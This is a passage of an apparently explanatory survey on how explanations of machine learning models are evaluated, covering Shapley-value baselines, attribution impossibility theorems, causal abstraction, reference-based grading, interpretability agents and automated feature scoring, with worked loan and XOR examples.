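*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) gives a short proof that the axioms determine every player's share. It starts with games whose value is 1 if every member of some group is present and 0 otherwise. The dummy axiom gives players outside the group nothing, and symmetry and efficiency make the members split the 1 equally. Every other game is a weighted sum of these games, so linearity determines its shares too.

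The axioms do not specify v, which depends on what replaces a missing input, as in deletion tests. Suppose the bank's network approves a loan when income is more than twice the debt, so it approves an applicant with an income of 90,000 and a debt of 10,000. To compute v, a researcher might replace his missing inputs with those of a *baseline* applicant. The table uses three baselines, all applicants whom the bank refuses.

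| Baseline applicant | Income's share | Debt's share |
|---|---|---|
| Income 40,000, debt 30,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Income 15,000, debt 10,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Income 90,000, debt 50,000 | 0 | 1 |

Every row satisfies all four axioms and correctly explains why the bank approved the applicant but refused that row's baseline. The axioms do not determine which comparison matters. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) makes this dependence on the baseline explicit, because its uniqueness theorem applies only after someone has specified how to remove inputs.

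SHAP averages over the training data instead of using one baseline, but the researcher must still choose how to fill in unknown inputs. In the earlier example of a network that uses income but ignores tax, tax receives no credit if the researcher fills them in independently of the known inputs. If the researcher uses likely values given the known inputs, tax receives half the credit because it reveals income. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, conclude that the variety of versions makes the usual appeal to uniqueness "meaningless". They propose a version with an explicit baseline and prove a separate uniqueness result for it.

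The axioms are also disputed. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that they suit models that add up separate contributions but not, for example, a model that multiplies its inputs. Let f = x1 × x2, where the inputs are independent and each averages zero. At x1 = 10 and x2 = 0.1, the output is 1, and Shapley values attribute half of it to each input. Yet raising x1 by 0.1 adds 0.01 to the output, while raising x2 by 0.1 adds 1.

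### Why importance scores can fail to predict changes

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a theorem about this kind of mismatch. The theorem covers any method that is both *complete* and *linear*, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores sum to the model's output minus the average output on the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of one-input functions, each input's score depends only on that input's function. The theorem considers a user who wants to know what happens near a particular input, for instance whether a slightly higher income would raise an applicant's chances.

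The theorem needs two assumptions. The baseline must include some values outside the neighbourhood that the user asks about. The possible models must also be varied enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with simple straight-line pieces outside it, which ordinary neural networks can do. Under these assumptions, for any rule that uses the scores to tell two kinds of local behaviour apart,

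sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

where the two terms are the probabilities of recognising each kind of behaviour in the least favourable model. Someone who ignores the scores and flips a coin also achieves 1.

A model with income as its only input illustrates the reasoning. Completeness requires the score for an income of 40,000 to equal f(40,000) minus the baseline output, say f(10,000). Suppose two models both output 0.7 at 10,000 and 0.5 at 40,000, but near 40,000 one model's output rises with income and the other's falls. Both receive a score of −0.2, although an applicant would have to change their income in opposite directions to raise the output. Changing the output at 10,000 can give either model any score without affecting its behaviour near 40,000.

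This is a worst-case result, and training might not produce such difficult models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether the scores could be used to tell which way to change an input and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Simpler methods that examine only the model's behaviour near the input, such as the gradient, did much better on some tabular datasets but not on images. The theorem rules out a common interpretation of Shapley values, but they still correctly divide the difference between the model's output and the baseline.

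*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose one network uses income and another, equally accurate, uses tax. A faithful ranking puts income first for one network and tax first for the other, a stable ranking must be the same for both, and a complete ranking cannot contain ties. Whether this is a problem depends on the purpose, since an auditor of one network has no reason to want the same ranking for another that works differently. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) also finds that scores for single inputs fail on very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and proposes scoring groups of inputs instead.

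### Several explanations that pass the same test

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether tests on a network's internals can settle which explanation is right, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of its inputs A and B is true. A network can compute XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". These algorithms always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps.

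The researchers found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own, and each had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates. When they started from candidate algorithms instead, both of the two they tested fitted the network with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, in 159 different ways altogether.

The number of interpretations is less surprising given that a single neuron can be read in more than one way. Suppose a neuron's activation is A + B, which can be 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if both 1 and 2 count as "on", and AND if only 2 does. Both readings are accurate, and the rest of the interpretation can be built around either.

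Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in a different set of neurons as a rival explanation, so some of the 85 circuits may differ only by a connection that does nothing. This would not explain why two different algorithms both passed. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates.

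Nobody can search a language model this way, so the result may not carry over to one. There is some evidence that it extends beyond the smallest networks, since a larger image classifier, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 valid circuits in its small final layers alone. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that circuit-level evidence did not hold up when seven reasonable choices of analysis were varied together. It also describes work by Bayat Makou and colleagues in which circuits with different structures carried out the same computation, so analyses that disagree about the components may still agree about the algorithm.

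### Matching any algorithm to any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a stronger result. Rotation is only one way to translate activations into new coordinates, and causal abstraction does not require it. If any reversible translation is allowed, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it, under these assumptions:

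- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because the translation can carry out the algorithm's computation itself. Since each input produces distinct activations, a flexible enough translation can identify the input, calculate the values the algorithm would have computed and store them in the new coordinates. When a researcher swaps one of these values, the reverse translation selects activations that make the later layers give the answer the algorithm predicts. The theorem doesn't apply to the small network for comparing pairs, because its neurons h1 and h2 are both zero whether the first pair is (0,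 0) or (1, 1), so no translation can recover x1 from them.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such translations, using small reversible neural networks. On the task of completing a sentence with the right person's name, they reached an IIA of 100% on untrained language models with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm with trained models too small to do the task. This last result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network succeeds at the task.

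The trained translations worked on new test examples, but IIA was low when the test used names that had not appeared in training. Sutter and colleagues also acknowledge that a translation may exist but be impossible to learn from limited data. Their result therefore shows that a perfect IIA means little until one knows how flexible the translation was, not that all causal abstraction is meaningless.

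*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) defines a valid language-model grader as one whose verdict changes when the graded property of a text changes and stays the same when only other things change. By the same standard, IIA with an unrestricted translation fails the first requirement, because its score can stay at 100% when a random network replaces the trained one.

### Restricting the translation

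The obvious remedy is to allow only simple translations, such as rotations. This choice can be justified without reference to human readers, because each layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's activations, so the next layer can easily use any variable that a weighted sum recovers. In experiments by Sutter and colleagues, IIA with linear translations roughly followed the language model's progress in learning the task, while the most flexible translation scored nearly 100% throughout.

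Yet Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify their intuition that the linear result is the right one. Linear translations sometimes had a higher IIA than the network's accuracy, which suggests that these translations can also learn part of the task. Some networks also store information in non-linear ways. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that no linear translation describes. Banning non-linear translations would give the wrong answer for these networks.

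Geiger, Harding and Icard instead accept that, in a minimal sense, every network implements every algorithm. Philosophers have faced this problem since at least the 1980s, when Hilary Putnam argued that loose definitions of computation let almost any physical object count as running any program. Geiger and colleagues reply that an implementation need not be a good explanation, which should also predict what the network does in new situations. For example, if a network really compares a price with two limits, the same variables should still work when the prices are in Turkish lira. The test on unseen names was of this kind, and it exposed a translation that had passed on ordinary test examples.

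Researchers can measure prediction on new inputs without human participants, but someone has to decide which inputs belong to the task. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that whether an explanation is good depends on the goals, limitations and background knowledge of the people who use it. They also expect the right restriction on translations to vary between systems and tasks.

### Stating the question or accepting several answers

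Bilodeau and colleagues instead conclude from their theorem that researchers should define the question precisely and then query the model directly. To find out whether an output is sensitive to an input, one can run the model on many nearby input values and see whether the output changes. If the output cannot change faster than a known rate, one can calculate how many runs are needed for a given reliability. For ten inputs, they estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases in which a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

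This approach needs no definition of simplicity, because it gives a yes or no answer to a question the user already understands. For the same reason, it does not provide a general account of the model. An applicant who asks whether a higher income would help gets a reliable answer, but she does not learn that debt matters unless she asks about that too.

Another reply is to stop expecting a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that physics has two formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different quantities but make identical predictions. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) ask that claims about a network be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and several explanations could meet all three conditions. Either algorithm is enough for someone who only wants to predict an XOR network's output. But an engineer who wants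 to disable the step that detects "both inputs are true" needs to know whether the network has such a step and where it is. Choosing between several accepted explanations also requires some other standard, and the usual candidate is simplicity.

### Simplicity without a reader

A researcher could build simplicity into the metric by subtracting a penalty:

score = IIA − λ × complexity

Complexity is hard to define, and so is choosing λ, the penalty for each unit of it. Sutter and colleagues compare this with an older debate, which they say was never resolved, about *probes*, small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations. A powerful probe can learn to compute the variable instead of reading it, so researchers proposed measuring how much the probe could memorise, or how many bits it takes to describe. Méloux and colleagues doubt that a penalty would settle their cases,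 where simplicity did not single out one explanation. They ask whether one extra node is a reason to dismiss an entirely different candidate.

Measuring the length of a description requires no human participants, but the result depends on the vocabulary of basic operations. "A or B, but not both" takes four operations using AND, OR and NOT, but only one if the vocabulary includes XOR. Changing the vocabulary can therefore change how two explanations rank, even though the network has not changed.

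Researchers could avoid relying on a human vocabulary by measuring a description's length in the network's own operations. Geiger, Harding and Icard give some support for this, citing evidence that neural networks tend to learn compressible solutions and that general algorithms sometimes replace memorised answers during training. A short description in those terms might therefore be closer to what the network learned. But a neuron that adds up 4,000 weighted activations counts as one operation even though no person could follow it, while a two-word description such as "detects French" may take thousands of operations. Researchers can define this count exactly, but like other measures of size, it is only a proxy for what readers understand.

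## Grading explanations against other explanations

Researchers who have no agreed definition of a correct explanation often pick an existing explanation as the standard and grade others by how closely they match it. This *reference explanation* may come from another explanation method, people who marked what they consider important, a published study of the model, or agreement among several explainers. The reference is itself an account of a model whose workings nobody can read directly, so it needs the same validation as the explanations being graded.

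Suppose 100 decisions each have one right explanation, and someone grades explainers against a reference that is right in 70 cases. A perfect explainer matches the reference in those 70 cases and scores 70%. A copy of the reference scores 100%. An explainer that is right in only 50 cases but repeats all 30 of the reference's errors scores 80%, which is higher than the perfect explainer's score.

In general, if the reference is right in a share r of cases and an explainer matches it in a share s, then

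s + r − 1 ≤ the explainer's true accuracy ≤ 1 − |s − r|

If the reference explanations are 70% accurate (r = 0.7), a score of 70% is compatible with an accuracy from 40% to 100%. With r = 0.99, the same score puts the accuracy between 69% and 71%. Grading against a reference therefore works well if the reference is known to be nearly perfect, but finding that out requires the correct explanations that the reference was meant to replace.

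### Another method's output

A catalogue of explanation metrics kept by DFKI, a German AI research centre, lists many studies that grade one explanation method by its similarity to another. These studies usually use SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, as the reference because of its theoretical grounding.

One example is the "completeness" metric for *counterfactual explanations*, which describe a change to the input that would reverse the decision. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, include it among seven common metrics that they compare with people's ratings. The researcher finds the k inputs with the largest SHAP values φ, ignoring signs (Liedeker and colleagues use k = 5), and calculates how much of their importance belongs to inputs that the counterfactual changes:

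completeness = Σ|φ| over the top k inputs that changed / Σ|φ| over all the top k inputs

"Reduce the debt to just under 20,000" is a correct counterfactual for the refused applicant, who has an income of 40,000 and a debt of 30,000. Its completeness depends on which baseline applicant is used to calculate the Shapley values. The table shows this for three baselines, all applicants whom the bank approves.

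| Baseline applicant | Income's share | Debt's share | Completeness of "reduce the debt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 90,000, debt 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Income 90,000, debt 30,000 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Income 45,000, debt 10,000 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

SHAP averages over many applicants instead of using one, so the grade depends on who is in the bank's data. A counterfactual that changes every column always scores 100%, even if most of the changes are unnecessary.

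The reference can also be misleading in a more basic way. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) and *The Explanation Game* (2025) describe models for which SHAP gives zero to the input that determines a prediction and non-zero values to inputs that do not matter for it. A model with two inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, is enough to produce this:

| x1 | x2 | Output |
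|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 4 |

When both inputs are 1, the output is 1 because x1 is 1, and changing x2 would make no difference. The average output is 1.5 when neither input is known, 1 when only x1 is known, 0.5 when only x2 is known, and 1 when both are. Learning x1 first lowers the average by 0.5, while learning it second raises it by 0.5, so its Shapley value is zero. The value of x2 is −0.5. The two values correctly sum to the difference between the output and the average, −0.5, but a researcher who grades explanations against them will fail the one that names x1 and pass the one that names x2.

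The values also depend on how the data was prepared. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that grouping a column such as age into custom brackets can change its importance rank. Whoever chooses the brackets can therefore change the standard for judging other explanations.

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, argue that deletion metrics have the same problem, because a deletion metric is an explanation method too. If a researcher deletes one word at a time and records the change in output, the results are already a set of importance scores, known as *leave-one-out*. To test whether a metric favours the method it resembles, they compared three methods on a model that classifies film reviews:

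- **Leave-one-out** deletes a word and measures the effect.
- **Marg** replaces the word with likely alternatives.
- **HEDGE** keeps the word and replaces the others with a blank "padding" symbol.

They then scored each method in three ways: by deleting the words it ranked highest, by replacing those words with likely alternatives, and by padding the words it ranked as unimportant. Higher scores are better in every column.

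| Method | Delete | Replace | Pad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | **0.541** | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | **0.391** | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | **0.978** |

Each method scores best on the test that changes the text in the same way the method does. Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use these metrics to compare methods at all. That seems too strong, because a deletion score measures how the model responded to a real change, which similarity to SHAP does not. But it is a mistake to treat the response to one kind of change as faithfulness in general.

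In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) show formally that for any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, there is a model and an input for which the two metrics rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders. They trace such conflicts to three choices: which inputs to compare, what response counts in an explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. The word "faithful" doesn't settle these choices, so they look for reasons to make them in the setting where people will use the explanation.

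A US lender that refuses a loan must send the applicant a notice listing the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues examined a US bank's proposed procedure for selecting these reasons by their average contribution under a Shapley method with explicit baselines. The form and legal purpose of the notice justified some of the procedure's choices but left others unresolved. Choosing a reference based on the explanation's form and purpose is reasonable, but it replaces a general measure of faithfulness with a separate argument for each use.

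Grading one method against another poses no problem when both are meant to calculate the same quantity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes checking that two methods explain the same output, treat missing inputs alike and use the same baseline, then measuring each method's approximation error against a calculation that uses more compute. Researchers should report a real disagreement only if the methods still differ. A fast approximation of Shapley values can be graded against values from a slower, more accurate calculation, but the grade measures how good the approximation is, not whether Shapley values were the right thing to calculate.

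### Human annotations

People can also supply the reference by marking the words or pixels they consider relevant. For images, a common test called the pointing game checks whether the most highlighted pixel lies inside a box that someone drew around the object. For written explanations, researchers compare the wording with a justification written by a person.

If the bank's loan officers marked the relevant facts about each applicant, many would mark employment. The false explanation "it looks at employment" would get a perfect score against their annotations, while the true one, "it looks at income and debt", might get zero. DFKI therefore classes comparison with human annotations as a test of plausibility. It counts comparison with a reference as a test of faithfulness only on artificial datasets that allow just one rationale.

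Ju and colleagues measured how far a model can depart from what annotators would expect. They trained a language model to answer four-option multiple-choice questions about a passage, and it got 65.7% right. When they replaced every question with an empty string, the model gave the same answer in 64.0% of cases, and in most of these its confidence fell by less than 0.1. Any annotator would mark the question as essential, but a faithful explanation of many of these answers would probably give it little weight. An unchanged answer doesn't quite prove that the model ignored the question, since the passage and the options might each have been sufficient, as in the OR example, but the small changes in confidence make this less likely.

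The same experiment counts against one proposed safeguard, which is to use annotations only where the model's answer is correct and confident, on the assumption that a model that gets the answer right probably used the right evidence. When the question was removed, the model kept its answer in 68.4% of the cases it had originally got right and 55.4% of those it had got wrong. Selecting correct answers would therefore have raised the share of cases where the model could do without the question.

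Annotations still provide some evidence, as Ju and colleagues accept. Most explanation methods never see the annotations, so a close match may reflect something the model learned. But in photographs with the object in the middle, a map that always points to the centre would do well at the pointing game with any model. A mismatch is even weaker evidence, because either the explanation or the model could be at fault. Annotations become more useful once other tests have shown an explanation to be faithful, because a mismatch then suggests that the model relies on evidence people consider irrelevant.

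### Published expert findings

Published studies of a model's circuits should make better references than annotations, because their conclusions come from experiments on the model. They are also becoming more important as a standard, because language models can now carry out such studies and the results need checking.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent of this kind from the language model Claude Opus 4.1. They gave it a task, 20 example prompts and a list of the components in a circuit that human researchers had already found. Most of these components were *attention heads*, which copy information from earlier words to the current position. For each component, the agent formed hypotheses, chose experiments and revised its hypotheses until it could describe the component's role. It could examine which words a head attended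 to, which next words the head's output favoured, and what changed when the head's activation came from a different prompt. Claude then grouped components with similar roles.

The references came from six published circuit analyses. Two concerned completing a sentence with the right person's name, in GPT-2 and Pythia-160M. The others covered comparing years, forming acronyms, recalling the colours of objects and tracking which object is in which box. A second language model, GPT-5, matched each of the agent's descriptions to one of the published ones. Haklay and colleagues also tested a simpler "one-shot" system, in which Claude received a fixed set of experimental results and wrote its descriptions in a single pass.

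Both systems came reasonably close to the published accounts, but neither matched them consistently. The agent did about as well as the one-shot system, even though it averaged 14 experiments per component. Its score did not reflect whether it tested its hypotheses on new kinds of sentence, for example by checking whether a head that handles people's names also handles companies. The grading was also lenient in places. GPT-5 had to choose one of the published descriptions, and the study of comparing years had only two, so random choices would be right about half the time.

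Some of the mismatches involved doubtful reference explanations. The study of Pythia-160M had labeled head 6 in layer 2 a "previous-token head", meaning it attends to the word just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then ran the head on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them. The label might still be fair for the original task, since the new texts were of a different kind, but an agent would have had good reason not to use it.

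The box-tracking study describes 40 heads as fetching the correct object. Haklay and colleagues checked all 40 on 500 examples and found that only 12 attended most to the correct object in more than half of the examples. One did so in 2%. Another head's output most favoured a wrong object from the prompt in 66% of examples. The published account may still be useful, since a group of heads may do a job together that few of them do reliably alone. But an agent graded against that account would lose marks for describing each head accurately.

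#### Memory and evidence

The agent may also have memorised the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the GPT-2 circuit without giving it any experiments to run, it named at least 16 of the 18 heads by number, with the roles given in the original study. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorised parts of the circuit. Claude's work as an agent showed no sign of this recall: it never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the published terminology, and still made errors in its descriptions. On the box-tracking task, Claude did not recall the study but guessed an algorithm similar to the published one, so a good match can occur without memory or evidence.

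To find out whether the agent used its evidence, Haklay and colleagues corrupted it. They mixed each experimental result with a randomly shuffled version of itself:

(1 − α) × original result + α × shuffled result

Both systems kept their accuracy on the GPT-2 circuit until α reached about 0.7, then got much worse. If they had relied only on memory, the noise should have made little difference, so they were clearly using the evidence.

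The good results at lower noise levels are harder to interpret. Suppose a head places 0.9 of its attention on the right name. At α = 0.6, that name keeps at least 0.36, while a random word receives 0.54. The random word looks more important in a single prompt, but over ten prompts the right name keeps its share and the random word usually changes, so a careful reader could recover the pattern. An agent that remembered the answer would produce equally stable results. The collapse at high noise does not rule out memory when the evidence was clean, because an agent may drop a remembered answer once the data contradict it. A fairer test would use circuits published after the model's training data ended, though the agent could still guess some of those.

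### Swapping attention heads

Haklay and colleagues propose an alternative that needs no published answers. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the model's behaviour nearly unchanged. An attention head has two sets of weights: KQ determines which words it attends to, and OV determines what information it passes on. The researchers exchange the KQ weights of two heads, run the model and measure how far its probabilities for the next word have moved, then do the same with the OV weights. They measure the movement by the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The distance between the heads is the average:

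distance = ½ (√JSD after swapping KQ + √JSD after swapping OV)

They calculated this for every pair of heads in a circuit, using 40 examples per task. A good grouping should put heads with small distances together. For each head, let a be its average distance to the rest of its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. The head's *silhouette score* is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

A head with a = 0.1 and b = 0.3 scores 0.67. A negative score means a head is closer to another group than to its own. The table gives the average over all heads. Each system produced 15 groupings per task, and the last column shows the correlation between a grouping's silhouette score and its agreement with the experts.

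| Task | Random | Expert | Agent, mean | Agent, best | One-shot, mean | Correlation with expert agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.74 |
| Names, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | 0.38 |

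The expert groupings score higher than the random ones on every task, and the systems' average scores are either between the two or roughly level with the expert scores. The year-comparison task is missing, presumably because the published study puts all its attention heads in one group.

The evidence for this measure comes partly from its agreement with the expert groupings it was meant to replace. This is not circular, because the calculation does not use the experts' labels, and nobody here trusts the measure for agreeing with the experts and then cites it to prove them right. The distances come only from swapping weights, whereas the experts relied mainly on attention patterns and replaced activations. We would not expect arbitrary groupings to beat random ones on all five tasks, so the agreement suggests that both the measure and the expert groupings capture something real about the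 heads.

It gives much less reason to prefer the measure where the two disagree. The agent's best grouping outscores the experts' on three tasks and may be an improvement, but it is the best of 15 by the same measure, and some groupings will score well by luck. The correlation is also close to zero for Pythia-160M, where Haklay and colleagues had challenged an expert label. Four of the seven published groups in that circuit, including the disputed group, contain a single head, and a silhouette score can't measure how well a head fits its group if the group has no other heads.

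The two approaches could also share an error. In the GPT-2 circuit, most of the published groups consist of heads from the same or neighbouring layers. Swapping heads from distant layers may cause more damage simply because each layer receives different inputs. If so, a grouping by layer alone would resemble the experts' and score well. Random groupings do not control for this, but groupings that keep neighbouring layers together would. Swapping two heads that barely affect the output also does little damage, so they would count as interchangeable even if they do different things.

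Even a sound version of the measure would grade only part of an explanation. It tests which heads belong together, so swapping the descriptions of two groups would not change the result. Haklay and colleagues call the measure a proof of concept and do not claim that it solves the other problems they found.

### Agreement among explainers

Another approach is to trust an explanation when several explainers agree on it, much as social scientists ask several people to code the same interview. Agreement is strong evidence when the explainers make independent errors. Suppose three explainers are each right in 70% of cases, and each picks at random among ten wrong answers when it errs. All three are right in about 34% of cases and all make the same error in about 0.03%, so a unanimous answer is almost certainly right.

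Now suppose that 20% of cases contain a trap that misleads all three explainers in the same way, and that each explainer is right in 87.5% of the other cases, so its overall accuracy is still 70%. The three are unanimous and right in 54% of cases, and unanimous and wrong in 20%. A unanimous answer is therefore right 73% of the time, hardly better than a single explainer's 70%. With ten explainers, a unanimous answer is right only 51% of the time, because they all agree less often outside the traps.

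Jain and Wallace argued that a language model's attention weights do not explain its decisions, because the weights rank words differently from established explanation methods. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) examined this argument in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*. This kind of test assumes that one of the methods is nearly ideal, as *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out, so they checked how well the established methods agreed with each other on five text datasets.

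On DistilBERT, a small transformer, two versions of SHAP put only 52% to 59% of word pairs in the same order, where 50% is chance. One version builds on integrated gradients and the other on DeepLIFT, and each agreed with the method it builds on for 70% to 80% of pairs. So the closest agreement reflected shared calculations and revealed little about the model. The established methods would also fail the agreement standard applied to attention weights. On one set of film reviews, attention agreed with DeepLIFT better than LIME did.

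Low agreement can also exaggerate how much explanations differ. For one film review, Neely and colleagues found almost no correlation between the methods' rankings, although the methods highlighted roughly the same words, because the calculation gives as much weight to the order of unimportant words as to that of important ones. They recommend that researchers stop grading attention-based explanations by agreement and instead check whether they fit human intuition in each case. But human intuition is also a doubtful reference, because fitting it shows only that an explanation is plausible.

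#### DECODE

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea of agreement to 16,384 features that a sparse autoencoder had found in the language model Gemma-2-9b. Three language models (Llama, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) each described every feature, and three automated interpretability scores graded every description. Kim and colleagues warn that language models write the descriptions and also do much of the grading. Llama does both, so its grading may miss errors in its own descriptions.

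To measure agreement, their system splits each description into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. An explainer's phrases share a total weight of 1. Each group's total weight is multiplied by

(number of explainers in the group − 1) / (number of explainers − 1)

and the sum over all groups is divided by the number of explainers. Suppose two explainers write only "missing things", while the third writes "missing things" and "court cases". The first group has a weight of 1 + 1 + ½ = 2.5 and involves all three explainers, so it counts in full. The second involves only one and counts for nothing. The agreement score is 2.5 / 3, or 0.83.

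Kim and colleagues' program shows this number to human experts, together with the texts that activate a feature, and the experts sort features into five categories. A feature may be well explained or too noisy to explain, the explainers may have missed a spelling pattern or a contextual pattern, or two features may divide one concept arbitrarily. Three experts each spent about two hours and gave a final category to between 85 and 106 features. A classifier trained on their choices labelled the remaining 16,000 or so.

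One pair of features shows why the explainers can agree and still miss a fault. The first was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which activated the second. The descriptions of both features were accurate but incomplete. An explainer that sees only texts that activate the first feature is unlikely to notice that "state" is missing, and a second explainer given similar texts will probably miss it too. One of the experts found the problem by comparing the two features.

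To test the labels, Kim and colleagues built a reference set from the 233 features that at least one expert had personally put in a final category. The table shows how well labels from different sources matched this set, measured by macro-F1, a score that gives each category equal weight and equals 1 for a perfect match.

| Source of labels | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Automated scores only | 0.36 |
| One expert and a classifier | 0.37 to 0.41 |
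| Two experts and their classifiers | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| Three experts and their classifiers | 0.62 |

The automated scores did worst on noisy features, classifying 58% of them as well explained. In individual sessions, experts correctly identified 67% to 87% of the noisy features.

Very little of the improvement from one expert to three came from experts agreeing. On this set, adding experts mostly replaced a classifier's guess with the label of someone who had inspected the feature, for a net gain of 158 correct labels. Majority voting, which was possible for only 33 features, added 9. The experts' own labels, without the classifier, had already scored between 0.60 and 0.65. None of the conditions in the table used the explainers' agreement score alone, so the experiment does not show how well that score identifies good descriptions.

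Seeing the explainers' agreement may also have made the experts less independent. One expert read the shared phrases before the texts and later had to reverse three labels, which Kim and colleagues attribute to anchoring on the phrases. The two who looked at the texts first did not have this problem. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend that people form their own view before seeing what the explainers agree on.

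The reference set has a similar weakness. One of the researchers and the language model Claude Opus 4.8 labelled it independently, but the researcher read the model's reasons before deciding on the final labels. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the set reflects this researcher's interpretation of the categories and is not independent ground truth. The 0.62 therefore measures how well three experts agreed with this researcher, who had more time than they did.

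## Language models that write and score explanations

The automated scores that were wrong about many noisy features in the DECODE experiment come from a pipeline without human participants. Each expert in that experiment needed about two hours for about 100 features, and a large sparse autoencoder can have more than 100,000 features. Researchers therefore rely on automated scores to compare autoencoders and to choose features for closer study.

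### From example texts to a score

The pipeline has four steps:

1. Run the model on many texts and record the feature's activity on every token (a word or part of a word).
2. Show some of the most active passages to a language model, the *explainer*, and ask for a short description of the pattern.
3. Give the description, but not the recorded activity, to a second language model, the *scorer*, and ask it to predict the feature's activity on other texts.
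4. Compare the predictions with the real activity.

In *simulation*, the scorer predicts a number for every token, usually from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the real activity *a* and the predicted activity *p* over all tokens:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(p − p̄)²)

Suppose a feature is active on "Monday" and "Friday" but not on other days, and the explainer describes it as "days of the week".

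| | Monday | was | cold | but | Friday | and | Sunday | weren't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activity | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted activity | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.75, so one false alarm in eight words lowered the score by a quarter. Halving every prediction would not change the score, because correlation does not depend on the scale of the numbers.

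Simulation is expensive, since the scorer must produce a number for every token. Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, added two tests that need only a yes or no for each text. In *detection*, the scorer decides whether a text activates the feature. In *fuzzing*, some of the words are marked, and the scorer decides whether those words fit the description. Both usually report balanced accuracy:

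balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of active texts accepted + share of inactive texts rejected)

Suppose a detection test has 20 active texts and 5 inactive ones. A scorer that accepts 18 of the active texts and rejects 3 of the inactive ones has a balanced accuracy of ½ × (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.75. A scorer that accepts every text classifies 80% of them correctly, but its balanced accuracy is only 0.5. In a fuzzing test, a scorer that accepts 16 of 20 correctly marked texts and rejects 4 of 5 wrongly marked ones has a balanced accuracy of ½ × (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8.

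Fuzzing requires a more precise explanation than detection does. If the active texts all list shop opening hours, the explanation "opening hours" may score as well on detection as "days of the week". In a fuzzing test, the marked words are "Monday" and "Friday", which gives the scorer a reason to prefer the second explanation.

EleutherAI estimated in 2024 that its pipeline could interpret 1.5 million GPT-2 features for about $1,300 using the open model Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

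### The first large study and its human raters

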